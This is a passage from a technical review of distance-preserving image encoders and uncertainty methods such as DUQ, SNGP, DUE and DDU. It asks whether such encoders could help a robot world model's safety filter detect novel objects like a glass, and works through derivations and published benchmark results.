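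Too strong a penalty can also make detection worse. On the clothing and digits test, the AUROC was 0.948 without the penalty but 0.934 with λ = 1. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training DUQ with a larger network did not give reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty and replaces it with spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input.

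The penalty does not enforce the lower bound for all pairs of images. Training computes the gradient only at training images, and the gradient describes only small changes to those images. The picture of a glass may differ from every training image by much more than that, so the encoder can still map it to the features of a block.

Even close to a training image, a gradient of length 1 requires sensitivity in only one direction. In the two-number example, if the penalty acts directly on the code z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, it becomes λ(w₁² + w₂² − 1)². This is zero for w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the encoder that ignores transparency incurs no penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their explanation of why the penalty works "speculative". The evidence that it works is the improvement on the house-number test.

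Penalising the gradient of each feature separately would cover more directions, but computing all these gradients takes a lot of computation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues estimated them with random projections, but found the estimates too noisy for larger datasets. Another way is to build the bounds into the network. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's feature extractor with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction, and drops the penalty.

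Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, compare features with learned reference vectors, or prototypes, trained to differ from one another, instead of using a Lipschitz constraint. They report better novelty detection than earlier single-pass methods. However, their proof that the method preserves distances establishes only an upper bound, which an encoder that gives every input the same code would also satisfy. The prototypes also come after the feature extractor, so they can't separate two images that have the same features.

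### Outputs that measure distance

Preserving distance helps little if the rest of the network does not respond to it. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends mainly on how far a code lies from the boundary between classes, so a very strange input can receive a confident prediction. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) showed this using data points arranged in two crescents. Networks with only a constrained encoder or only a distance-sensitive output were overconfident far from the data, while a network with both became uncertain there.

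Ensembles can fail in the same way. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained one on the crescents, its members all learned nearly the same diagonal boundary and agreed almost everywhere else. So even with a better encoder, an ensemble's members would not be guaranteed to disagree more about the glass.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses a worst-case argument to show why a classifier needs a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. If anything could happen outside that data, the best classifier uses its own prediction on familiar inputs and gives every class the same probability elsewhere. Three kinds of output provide the distance measure this requires.

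**Distance to class centroids.** DUQ uses the kernel value of the nearest centroid. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes the resulting uncertainty as

u(x) = 1 − max_c K_c(x)

With σ = 0.1, a vector whose average squared difference from the nearest centroid is 0.001 has K = exp(−0.05) = 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. If the average squared difference is 0.04, K = exp(−2) = 0.14 and the uncertainty is 0.86. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous familiar image can lie between two centroids and score as high as a novel one. The score therefore mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

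Predicting the next latent state is regression, since the target is a list of numbers, not a class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues wrote in 2021 that DUQ's loss cannot be extended to regression. An engineer could still cluster the recorded codes and actions, use the cluster centres as centroids and train the dynamics model with its own loss. This would use DUQ's score but not its training method, and the encoder would need a separate constraint.

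**A Gaussian process layer.** This layer's predictive variance grows with distance from the training codes:

u(z) = 1 − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

The vector k contains the similarity exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/2) of the new code to each training code zᵢ. The matrix K contains the similarities among the training codes, and s² is the noise variance. With a single training code at 0 and s² = 0.01, the variance is u = 1 − exp(−z²)/1.01, which is 0.01 at z = 0, 0.64 at z = 1 and almost 1 at z = 3.

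This type of output suits regression. The layer would take the current code and action as input and predict each number of the next code. The variance formula does not contain the targets, so if all those numbers share the same kernel and noise level, one variance applies to all of them. A safety filter could compare this variance with a threshold, as it does with ensemble disagreement.

Exact inference with a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, which is too slow for a million recorded steps. Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), by Liu and colleagues, approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed set of random features. Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), by van Amersfoort and colleagues in 2021, instead uses a small set of learned reference points.

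The choice between SNGP and DUE matters when a robot has many recordings. The SNGP layer is a linear model on a finite set of features, so its uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even in regions with no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained both methods on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data. SNGP was very uncertain in the gap when trained on 1,000 examples, but with a million it was as confident there as on the training data, while DUE remained uncertain.

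**A Gaussian mixture.** Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, trains an ordinary classifier with a constrained encoder and then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. The density of a code is

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where π_c is the share of training images in class c, and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of their features. The novelty score is −log q(z). Suppose z is a single number and two equally common classes have means 0 and 4 and standard deviation 1. The score is 1.6 at either mean, 2.9 halfway between them and 19.6 at z = 10.

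A world model has no classes, but after training, engineers can fit a mixture to recorded codes, or to codes joined with actions, without changing the dynamics model. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) similarly fits a Gaussian mixture to codes from a retail robot's control policy. It scores a new code by its distance from the nearest component, adjusted for that component's spread. The encoder's input is measurements of the robot's own body, not camera images, so this score could not detect a glass on the table.

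Each of these scores should use the new image's code, at least at the start of a rollout, since the dynamics model may draw a predicted code towards the training data and make it look familiar. The scores also measure only how unfamiliar a situation is and don't predict what might happen in it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that such methods do not represent several competing explanations at once, such as the glass being solid and the glass being fragile.

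### Fewer numbers in the code than in the image

An encoder that compresses images cannot be bi-Lipschitz on every possible image. This follows from invariance of domain, a theorem of topology about open sets. An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, so in an open set of images, every pixel value can vary slightly, independently of the others. The theorem states that a continuous one-to-one map from an open set of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space produces another open set.

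If a continuous encoder maps an open set of images with n numbers each to codes with m < n numbers, some images must share a code. Otherwise, adding n − m zeros to each code would give a continuous one-to-one map into n dimensions. Its outputs would all lie in a flat slice that contains no n-dimensional ball, which contradicts the theorem. A bi-Lipschitz encoder is continuous and one-to-one, so it cannot map such a set to these shorter codes.

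Mapping a square to a line shows how the bounds fail. A 100 × 100 grid of points in the square, spaced 0.01 apart, gives 10,000 codes on the line. The lower bound keeps these codes at least 0.01 · L₁ apart, so they span at least about 100 · L₁. The furthest corners of the grid are 1.4 apart, so the upper bound limits the span to 1.4 · L₂. L₂ must therefore be at least 71 times L₁. A 1,000 × 1,000 grid over the same square raises this minimum to about 708 times, and no finite ratio is enough for the whole square.

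Two colour images of 128 by 128 pixels hold 98,304 numbers. A Dreamer-type latent state with 1,024 numbers for its categorical variables (32 × 32) and 512 for its memory holds 1,536, one sixty-fourth as many. The sampled categorical code can take only finitely many values, so the distance-preserving condition makes more sense for the probabilities from which the model samples the code.

The limit applies to open sets of images, which consist mostly of meaningless noise. Photographs of a block on a table form a much thinner set, because they vary only with the block's position and orientation, the lighting and a few other factors. An encoding of 1,536 numbers could preserve distances within that set. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that strict preservation is impossible for a network that compresses, and probably undesirable. They aim for approximate preservation instead. For novelty detection,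 though, the set must also include images of glasses and sponges, which do not appear in the recordings.

The theorem also does not make an encoder likely to merge a particular glass and block. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random linear map can approximately preserve distances among a finite number of images. For a million recorded images and one new one, a random map to 1,536 numbers keeps every squared distance from the new image to a recorded one within 30% of its true value, up to a common scale. If the map was chosen independently of the images, the chance of failure is at most about two in a million.

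A random map would be a poor encoder for planning, because it would preserve every flicker of the lamp as accurately as the position of the block. But the calculation suggests that the size of the code is not the main reason the encoder loses information about the glass.

In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried a reversible network, which lets one recompute the input exactly from the output instead of compressing it. This worked on the two crescents, but on images they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. They concluded that reducing the number of dimensions is part of why these models work.

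### Distance in pixels and difference in meaning

Even an encoder that preserved distances perfectly would preserve only the chosen distance d. Postels and colleagues criticize the approach in general for relying on a fixed measure of distance, which is hard to choose for complex data. If the measure is poorly chosen, the encoder may discard useful information or react too strongly to irrelevant changes.

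In a picture of 128 by 128 pixels with colour values between 0 and 1, a shadow across a quarter of the picture might lower all three colour values of 4,096 pixels by 0.2. The distance between the pictures with and without the shadow is then √(4,096 × 3 × 0.2²), or about 22. If a glass replaces a block and changes all three colour values of 400 pixels by 0.3, the distance is √(400 × 3 × 0.3²), or about 10. Measured in pixels, the harmless shadow is more than twice as large a change as the glass.

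With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the shadow can move the code by 11 to 44 units and the glass by 5 to 21. An encoder could satisfy the bounds by moving the code 11 units for the shadow and 21 for the glass, which would suit a safety filter. But the bounds also allow 44 for the shadow and 5 for the glass, in which case a threshold loose enough to tolerate the shadow would miss the glass.

Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that the condition usually leads a network to preserve a meaningful distance, because the upper bound limits its response to meaningless changes in the pixels and the lower bound stops it from ignoring meaningful ones. This holds if d measures meaning, as they assume in their definition. If d is pixel distance, the bounds don't distinguish a shadow from a glass, and only the training data can make the encoder respond more strongly to one than the other. The encoder may learn to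 respond weakly to shadows from recordings in which they move, but it won't learn to respond strongly to a glass if the recordings contain none.

### Distance between features or between outcomes

One reply is to measure distance in the feature space of a network φ pretrained on a large and varied collection of images:

d(o, o′) = ‖φ(o) − φ(o′)‖

Such a network has usually learned to distinguish many kinds of object under different lighting, so a glass would probably change d more than a shadow would. But if φ gives two images the same features, d is zero and the lower bound no longer keeps their latent states apart. A greasy block might have nearly the same features as a dry one, for example. If the world model uses φ itself as its encoder, the condition holds automatically with L₁ = L₂ = 1 and adds no protection.

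The condition could be more useful when new layers are trained on top of an encoder. Some of the robot world models in *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) use an adapter that compresses the features of a frozen pretrained encoder. An adapter trained on pictures of blocks could map a glass and a block to nearly the same output, even though the encoder's features for them differ. A limit on how much the adapter can shrink distances would discourage this.

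World models with good features still need a novelty detector. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) observe that most world models built on pretrained image features need training data covering nearly all states and actions to keep their predictions from diverging. They add a variational autoencoder that checks whether planned actions would take the model outside its training data.

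Another reply is to measure distance by behaviour. A bisimulation metric turns the idea of behaviourally indistinguishable states into a number:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

Here r is the reward, P(s, a) is the distribution of next states and γ is a discount factor below 1. W is the smallest average distance between next states, measured by d itself, over all ways of matching the two distributions. If each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance between the two next states.

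Suppose the only reward is −1 on the step after something breaks, when the trial ends. Shards and a lifted block are then a distance of 1 apart. A firm grip brings no immediate reward with either object, but it turns the glass into shards and lifts the block. With γ = 0.9, the glass and the block are therefore 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 apart. A block in shadow and a block in light are 0 apart, because every action has the same result for both. A safety filter needs the distance between the glass and the block to be the larger of these two.

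As with the yes-or-no version of the test, the recordings do not show what a firm grip does to a glass. If a world model estimates r and P from codes and the encoder has merged the glass with a block, the estimated distance between them is zero, which seems to justify the merger. The reward must also reflect the damage, because if it measures only whether the arm lifted the object, the metric may ignore a crack. Versions of the metric computed from only one policy's actions can miss differences that appear under other actions, such as those of the fallback policy.

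Some recent world models are judged partly by distances related to behaviour. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) compares distances between codes with the length of the shortest route between positions in a simulated two-room environment. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall may be close in the picture but far apart for a robot. Route length is useful for planning, but it depends on where things are, not what they are made of, so it would not distinguish a glass from a block in the same place.

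### World models and robot control

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no latent world model or robot controller that requires its image encoder to preserve distances, though such systems may exist. No one has yet measured whether this requirement would help a latent safety filter detect a novel object.

The closest work is the regularizer of Yu and colleagues, which keeps the dynamics model sensitive to the action, not the encoder to the image. For a predicted next code F(z, a), it adds the average of

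max(0, g − ‖∂F/∂a‖²)

to the training loss. The derivative measures how strongly the prediction responds to a change in the action. The penalty applies when its squared size falls below the target g and is zero above it. Yu and colleagues apply it only where the recordings are dense, because a strong response elsewhere could amplify errors.

In Yu and colleagues' version of the block-stack task, a filter failed in 19.6% of 1,000 trials with the ordinary world model and 15.0% with the regularized one. On a real mobile robot steered at random, an ensemble-based filter kept 15% of 50 runs safe with the ordinary model and 75% with the regularized one. A filter that scored distance to the nearest recorded transitions improved from 24% to 38%. They link its weaker results to the difficulty of using distances between codes when real scenes vary more than the recordings can cover.

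The same penalty could apply to the encoder, with the image in place of the action, but it would have the same weakness as DUQ's penalty. Yu and colleagues note that their measure sums the response over all directions without ensuring a response in each one. An action for a robot arm has perhaps seven numbers, so the measure can miss only a few directions. An image has tens of thousands, so an encoder could reach the target by responding strongly to a block's position while ignoring whether the block is glass.

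## Spectral normalization of residual encoders

A gradient penalty acts only at the training images, and it slows training. Spectral normalization instead limits the weights of each layer, so the limit applies to every possible image. By itself, this limit prevents only excessive stretching. In a residual network, which has shortcuts around its layers, a strict enough limit also prevents collapse.

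### Measuring how far a layer stretches its input

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The constant cancels out when one compares two inputs, and the simple function does not push them further apart. How far the layer can stretch a difference therefore depends on W. The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector:

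‖W‖₂ = max ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every other vector is a mixture of these two perpendicular directions, so the matrix stretches no vector by more than a factor of 3, which is its spectral norm.

Computing the norm of a large matrix exactly after every training step would take too long. Power iteration estimates it:

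1. Start with any vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Wv and rescale u to length 1.
3. Compute Wᵀu, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new v.
4. The estimate λ̂ is the length of Wv. Repeat from step 2 for a better one.

For the example, starting from (1, 0), whole numbers make the calculation easy to follow by hand:

| Round | Direction of v | W times that vector | Estimate λ̂ |
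|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | √5 / 1 = 2.236 |
| 1 | (5, 4) | (14, 13) | √365 / √41 = 2.984 |
| 2 | (41, 40) | (122, 121) | √29,525 / √3,281 = 2.9998 |

Each multiplication lengthens the part of v along (1, 1) three times as much as the part along (1, −1), so v soon points almost exactly along (1, 1).

The rescaling step in SNGP, which Liu and colleagues published in 2020, is

W ← (c / λ̂) W if λ̂ is greater than c; otherwise W stays as it is

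where c is the chosen limit. With c = 0.9 and λ̂ = 3, the matrix shrinks to 0.3W, with rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). It now multiplies lengths by 0.9 along (1, 1) and by 0.3 along (1, −1). Training repeats the estimate and the rescaling after every update of the weights.

Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early leaves the rescaled matrix with too large a norm. In the example, using the starting estimate of 2.236 would have given a norm of 0.9 × 3 / 2.236 = 1.21. Mukhoti and colleagues run only one round per training step. This is usually enough if each round starts from the previous v, because the weights change little between steps.

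### Convolutions and normalization layers

An image encoder mostly uses convolutions, which slide a small filter across the picture. A convolution is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix with a row for every output position, and the norm of this matrix can be much larger than the norm of the filter. For example, a 3 by 3 filter with nine weights of 0.3 has a norm of 0.9 when treated as a list of numbers, but on an evenly grey area it returns 2.7 times the pixel value.

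Power iteration can estimate the spectral norm of a convolution by applying the convolution in place of W and the corresponding transposed convolution in place of Wᵀ. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) explain that the calculation can be exact for one-pixel filters. For larger filters they use an approximation that gives a lower bound on the exact value, so a layer can exceed the limit after rescaling. Postels and colleagues (2022) noted that a method for computing the exact singular values of a convolution, the largest of which is the spectral norm, takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

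Batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales each channel of features, can stretch distances too. It multiplies a channel by γ/√Var, where γ is a learned number and Var is the channel's variance. A channel with γ = 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 is multiplied by 5. In ordinary trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found factors up to about 12, with 95% of channels above 1. SNGP limits only the convolutions, while DUE also rescales γ, which puts a finite upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch distances.

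### Why the encoder needs shortcuts

Limiting the norm does not by itself stop an encoder from discarding information. The two-number encoder that ignores transparency has weights of 0.99 and 0, so its norm is 0.99 and it meets a limit of 1, and a layer whose weights are all zero meets any limit.

A residual block adds a layer's input to its output, h(x) = x + g(x). The direct path for x is the shortcut, or residual connection. Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor c. For two inputs a distance d apart,

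h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The first bracket has length d and the second has length at most cd. In the worst case for collapse, the second points in exactly the opposite direction to the first. In the worst case for stretching, both point the same way. Therefore

(1 − c) d ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) d

The rescaled matrix 0.3W reaches both limits. The block stretches differences along (1, 1) by a factor of 1.9 if g(x) = 0.3Wx, and shrinks them to 0.1 of their length if g(x) = −0.3Wx.

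In a chain of blocks the factors multiply. Liu and colleagues state this as a proposition for any number of blocks. For eight blocks it gives:

| Limit c | Smallest guaranteed factor | Largest possible factor | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 26 | 6,561 |
| 0.9 | 0.00000001 | 170 | 17 billion |
| 1 | 0 | 256 | No limit |
| 3 | 0 | 65,536 | No limit |

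By the earlier condition, a glass is certain to stand out only if it changes the picture by more than the ordinary variation between pictures of a block, multiplied by the figure in the last column. Two colour pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, can be at most about 222 apart. For the guarantee to apply with c = 0.5, ordinary pictures of a block would therefore have to lie within 0.034 of each other. A brightness change of 0.001 across the picture moves it by 0.22, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

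A real network may preserve differences far better than the worst case, in which every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. But once c reaches 1, a single block can erase a difference completely. For example, if g(x) = (0, −x₂), then g never increases the distance between two inputs, but h(x) = x + g(x) = (x₁, 0) has lost the transparency.

Shortcuts may still help when the guarantee is vacuous. In the earlier two-number encoder, weight decay removed transparency because x₂ could reach the code only through the weight w₂. In a residual block, weight decay shrinks g's response to x₂, but the shortcut still passes x₂ on unchanged. Properties that don't affect the loss therefore tend to survive. This reasoning applies only to properties that never vary in training. If transparency varied randomly and interfered with the prediction, g could still learn to cancel it, and a final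 layer that compresses the features could also drop it.

### The limits that the methods use

Van Amersfoort and colleagues set c to 3 in DUE, as did Mukhoti and colleagues in DDU, at least for their experiment with handwritten digits. The formula for the lower bound then gives 1 − 3 = −2, which rules nothing out because distances are never negative. A block in the usual Wide ResNet also contains two convolutions, so a limit of 3 on each lets g stretch distances by up to a factor of 9 even before batch normalization.

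These values came from experiments rather than from the proposition. For DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the lowest limit that did not significantly reduce accuracy, a procedure they describe as similar to the one for SNGP. Mukhoti and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation. Liu and colleagues made c adjustable because batch normalization and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also change how much a layer stretches its input.

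In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues defend a looser limit for two reasons. Their proposition assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, which is rarely true in practice. A very strict limit also pushes every block towards returning its input unchanged, which leaves the network little capacity to learn its task. They therefore tune the limit, which is a reasonable way to build a classifier but means that the case for the method depends on experiments.

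### Image-classification results from 2020 and 2021

The main experiments are several years old and use small photographs. All three papers used the test with CIFAR-10 and SVHN house numbers on a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer.

| Method | Measure | Ordinary network | Method's result | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP, 2020 | AUPR | 0.781 | 0.990 | 0.964 (ten networks) |
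| DUE, 2021 | AUROC | 0.932 | 0.958 | 0.967 (five networks) |
| DDU, 2021 | AUROC | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 (five networks) |

AUPR summarises what fraction of alarms are correct as the detector catches more of the novel images. It depends on the proportion of novel images in the test, so the first row's AUPR is not comparable with the other two.

The single networks came close to the ensembles or beat them while using much less compute. SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 38.1 for the ensemble and 3.9 for the ordinary network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.9%, against 96.0% for the ordinary network. DUE lost slightly more accuracy, with 95.6% against 96.2%, but took only 3% longer to train. Each member of these ensembles was a complete network with its own feature extractor, unlike an ensemble of dynamics models that share an encoder.

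SNGP also replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, so comparing it with an ordinary network tests two changes at once. Liu and colleagues tested the changes separately. The table gives the AUPR for each pair of familiar and novel datasets.

| Network | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
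| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |

For the networks trained on CIFAR-100, neither change helped on its own, but together they raised both scores by four to six points. This supports the argument that an encoder has to preserve distance and the output has to respond to it. Adding spectral normalization to a network that already had the Gaussian process raised the AUPR only from 0.976 to 0.990, which is a fairer estimate of its contribution than the gain of 0.2 suggested by the first column.

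Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUE on regression, which is closer to what a dynamics model does. The task was to predict how a medical treatment would affect individual infants, using a table of about 750 cases rather than images. When the 10% of cases with the most uncertain predictions went to an expert, the error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when a random 10% went instead. The corresponding errors for an ensemble of five networks were 0.76 and 1.14.

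DDU did less well on a larger and harder test. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and used ImageNet-O, a set of deliberately difficult pictures, as the novel images. DDU's AUROC was 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one. Ensembles of three of the same networks scored 0.555 and 0.580. All four scores were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Separating the shortcuts from the normalization

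Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate the benefit of DDU with histograms of the digit and clothing densities described earlier. The densities overlapped for LeNet (AUROC 0.714) and VGG-16 (AUROC 0.890), which have no residual connections. They hardly overlapped for ResNet-18, a residual network with spectral normalization (AUROC 0.999).

Images with the same features have the same density, so if the histograms don't overlap, none of the novel images tested has the same features as a familiar one. Overlap doesn't prove that any do, because different features can have equal density, for example on opposite sides of a class average. More importantly, the histograms include no ResNet-18 without spectral normalization, so the clear separation could come from the shortcuts, the normalization or some other difference between the networks.

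The same problem affects the 2021 comparison of deep kernel models. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, which has no shortcuts, and the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet with spectral normalization.

In an appendix, Mukhoti and colleagues make the missing comparison on photographs, testing the same networks with and without spectral normalization. The table gives the AUROC of the feature density. Tiny-ImageNet is another set of small photographs.

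| Network | Trained on | Novel images | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.893 | 0.896 |
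| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.743 | 0.741 |

In the network without shortcuts, spectral normalization made almost no difference, as the derivation predicts. In the residual network, it usually helped a little, and in one case by five points. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts probably matter more than the limit on stretching. The two networks also differ in size and accuracy, so the table is better evidence for the effect of normalization than for the effect of shortcuts.

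Charpentier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They compared encoders with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with residual connections plus a limit on stretching. They tried each with DUE and with NatPN, a method that estimates the density of the features. Combining residual connections with the limit reduced collapse, but they attribute most of the effect to the residual connections. Novelty detection improved on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of medical images.

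The constraint also made the classifiers less accurate on altered versions of familiar images, as with the coloured digits mentioned earlier. For a robot, this could mean better detection of a glass but worse predictions under a new lamp.

Pretraining can greatly affect how well a model detects novel images. In another experiment by Charpentier and colleagues, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, DUE's average detection score was 80.0 out of 100 without pretraining, 90.2 with pretraining on ImageNet, and 72.4 with pretraining on only a tenth of CIFAR-100. Part of the gain from ImageNet may come from overlap between the datasets, because ImageNet contains many kinds of object that count as novel in the test. That overlap might be useful in a robot, since an encoder that has already learned to tell glasses from blocks is more likely to map them to different latent states.

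### Calibration as the scene changes gradually

Most of these experiments compare two clearly different sets of images. In 2022, Postels and colleagues asked whether the uncertainty also rises with the model's error when images change gradually, which they call calibration.

Suppose a robot's workroom gets darker in four steps. A distance-based score might rise from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, while the robot's prediction error stays at 0.1 for the first three steps and then jumps to 0.9. The score perfectly separates the dark room from the bright one, but you can't tell from it when the predictions stop working. Postels and colleagues observe that a detector can find novel images without accounting for the predictive model, whereas calibration depends on that model's errors.

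They tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and other methods that estimate uncertainty from a single pass, first on image classification with increasingly strong artificial corruptions. They then tested segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene, on corrupted photographs and under changing conditions in a driving simulator. They compared these methods with ensembles, an ordinary network's own uncertainty and a method based on dropout. The single-pass methods worked on these larger tasks and detected novel images well, but many were poorly calibrated as conditions changed. For some of the techniques, the strength of the constraint was only weakly related to detection and calibration, so tightening a limit such as c does not reliably improve either.

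The results for SNGP offer a partial reply. Postels and colleagues write that the 2020 paper on SNGP examined calibration only on familiar data, but in fact Liu and colleagues also report it for corrupted images. They used the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, for which lower is better:

| Corrupted dataset | Ordinary network | Gaussian process only | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
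|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.239 | 0.166 | 0.117 | 0.138 |

Both findings can be right. A classifier's confidence may match its accuracy on average over many corruptions even if its uncertainty score poorly predicts how the error grows as one corruption gets stronger.

DDU suggests a different answer, which is to use separate scores. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the Gaussian mixture that best estimates density does not in general give the best-calibrated class probabilities. DDU therefore uses density only to decide whether an image is familiar and, if it is, takes its confidence from the ordinary classifier output. A latent safety filter could similarly apply a novelty threshold first, then use the dynamics model's predicted spread for scenes that pass. The objection remains, because the threshold still has to fall where the predictions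 become unreliable, and the familiar recordings don't include that point.

### What downsampling removes

The bounds on a residual block assume that the shortcut passes its input on unchanged. But image encoders also have to reduce the picture's height and width, usually by half at a time, and the shortcut must then shrink the picture too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that these steps are not bi-Lipschitz and that DUE's uncertainty estimates therefore have no guarantee.

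In a standard residual network, the shortcut at a downsampling step uses only the top-left pixel of every 2 by 2 patch. If a highlight on the glass brightens one of the other three pixels by 0.4, the shortcut's output does not change. Mukhoti and colleagues average the whole patch instead, so the same highlight changes the output by 0.1. They also replace the function that sets negative numbers to zero with one that multiplies them by 0.01, so that differences between negative features shrink without disappearing.

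If two pixels in a four-pixel patch get brighter by 0.4 and the other two get darker by 0.4, the patch's average doesn't change. A shortcut that averages patches therefore keeps coarse differences (low frequencies), such as the outline of a large object, and loses fine patterns (high frequencies). The learned branch g could still pass on the fine patterns, but the limit on its weights doesn't require it to.

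*Can Convolutional ResNets Approximately Preserve Input Distances?* (Smith, van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2021) analyses residual networks in terms of frequency. Postels and colleagues cite it as an explanation of why spectral normalization is effective in such networks. Liu and colleagues cite it for the limitation mentioned earlier, that a compressing network cannot preserve distances exactly. The difference between coarse and fine detail would matter for a robot, because replacing a block with a glass changes the outline, while a hairline crack or a film of grease might change only the texture.

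### Using an earlier layer instead

Spectral normalization has to be part of training. Builders who already have a trained world model would need to retrain the encoder, and then the dynamics model and the safety value that depend on its codes. The probabilistic skip connections of Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid this by reading uncertainty from an earlier layer of the existing network, where the features may not have collapsed yet. Despite the name, they don't add shortcuts to the encoder. The method has four steps:

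1. For each layer, calculate the warning sign described earlier, the ratio of the variance within classes to the total variance.
2. Measure how accurately each layer's features classify validation images by the nearest class average.
3. Choose the layer with the highest accuracy among those whose ratio is above 0.2, or combine two layers if the ratio is close to the cutoff.
4. Compress that layer's features to a shorter vector and fit a Gaussian process, a Gaussian mixture or another distance-sensitive model to it.

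Suppose a layer produces a single number, and two equally common classes have averages of 0 and 4. If the standard deviation within each class is 1, the total variance is 1 + 4 = 5, and the ratio of within-class to total variance is exactly 0.2. If a later layer has the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.25/4.25 ≈ 0.06, and the method rejects that layer.

Jimenez and Katzfuss report that their method matches or exceeds single-pass methods that require changes to training. With their method, a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, performed as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalization. If a network without residual connections or special training still has useful features at an intermediate layer, at least part of the collapse happens in later layers, and constraining every layer may be unnecessary.

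In a world model, the ratio and the accuracy are difficult to compute because both require class labels, which robot recordings usually lack. The builders could group scenes by object or by cluster, or use the deep Vecchia ensemble, an older method that builds models on all the intermediate layers and applies to regression. The selection also uses only familiar images, so it may choose a layer that keeps plenty of variation among blocks but has lost the property that distinguishes a glass.

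Also, an earlier layer can only provide a warning, because the fallback policy would still act on the merged code. The filter would therefore have to stop the robot or ask for help after a warning.

### A Dreamer-style encoder, layer by layer

The experiments above concern classifiers and other networks with labelled targets. The usual encoder in the Dreamer series departs from the assumptions behind the bounds in several ways.

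The encoder begins with a stack of convolutions that halve the image's height and width, typically without shortcuts. Spectral normalization would limit how much each convolution stretches the difference between two inputs, but would not stop it from shrinking that difference to zero. The results for VGG-16 suggest that adding the normalization to such a stack would achieve little. For it to help, the builders would first have to replace the convolutions with residual blocks, preferably with averaging in the shortcuts. The halving would still remove some fine patterns.

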